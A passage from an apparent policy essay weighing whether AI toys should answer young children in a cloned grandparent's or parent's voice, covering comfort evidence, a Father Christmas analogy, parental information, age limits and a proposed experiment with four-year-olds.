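Opponents can argue that no disclosure is good enough for three-year-olds, who will probably miss most of its meaning however carefully designers phrase it. A warning that the listener can't understand mainly protects the company. Any mistake harms the child and her grandmother, even though a plain computer voice could have given the same answer.

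Supporters can argue that familiar voices comfort children. Children who heard their mother's recorded voice after surgery reported about half as much pain as other children, and a parent who is in hospital or abroad with the army may have no better way to be present at bedtime. They can also argue that parents know their own children. Many parents let their children believe in Father Christmas for years, and few people think this does any harm. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) makes the related argument that the toy ban would deny children technologies that might benefit them.

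The evidence on comfort comes from recordings of words the mothers really said. It supports letting children hear a familiar voice but gives little support to letting an AI improvise in that voice. A father who is away can have a clone of his voice read books he has chosen, and he can record a message for nights when his daughter can't sleep. But she probably most wants to ask him when he is coming home, and a chatbot should not guess the answer.

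The comparison with Father Christmas is a better argument, because it shows that letting a child believe something false isn't always wrong. But parents control what Father Christmas says and know what he has promised, and he has no reputation with the child outside the game. A parent doesn't know what a language model will say in Grandma's voice, and what it says can affect her reputation with the child.

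Parental control also works only if parents have the information they need. They can't tell by listening that one toy guesses ten times as often as another. Nearly half of the early-years workers in the Cambridge survey said they didn't know where to find reliable information on AI safety for young children, and parents are unlikely to find it much easier. Safety labels could provide some of this information, which would strengthen the case for leaving the choice to parents.

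Another objection to a ban is that determined families will use free software to build their own talking Grandma, without any safeguards. Some probably will, but that takes more effort than buying a toy. A product that reads aloud in Grandma's voice and answers in a different one would give most families what they want, so fewer would have a reason to build their own.

The case against open-ended answers in a relative's voice seems stronger for children under five, mainly because a child that young loses little without them. From about six, many children can follow an explanation and check some answers, so parents can reasonably make more of the decision. Age is only a rough guide, though. A parent can learn more about what her child understands by asking where Grandma is and whether Grandma really said what the speaker said about wolves.

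An experiment could test the main disagreement. Researchers would show four-year-olds how a voice clone works, let them make it say silly things, and then have it give wrong answers they can't check. Other four-year-olds would get the same demonstration but hear the answers in an ordinary computer voice. If both groups believed the answers equally often, the opponents' case would be much weaker. If the children who heard their grandmother's cloned voice believed more of the answers despite the demonstration, then explaining the technology better would not be enough.
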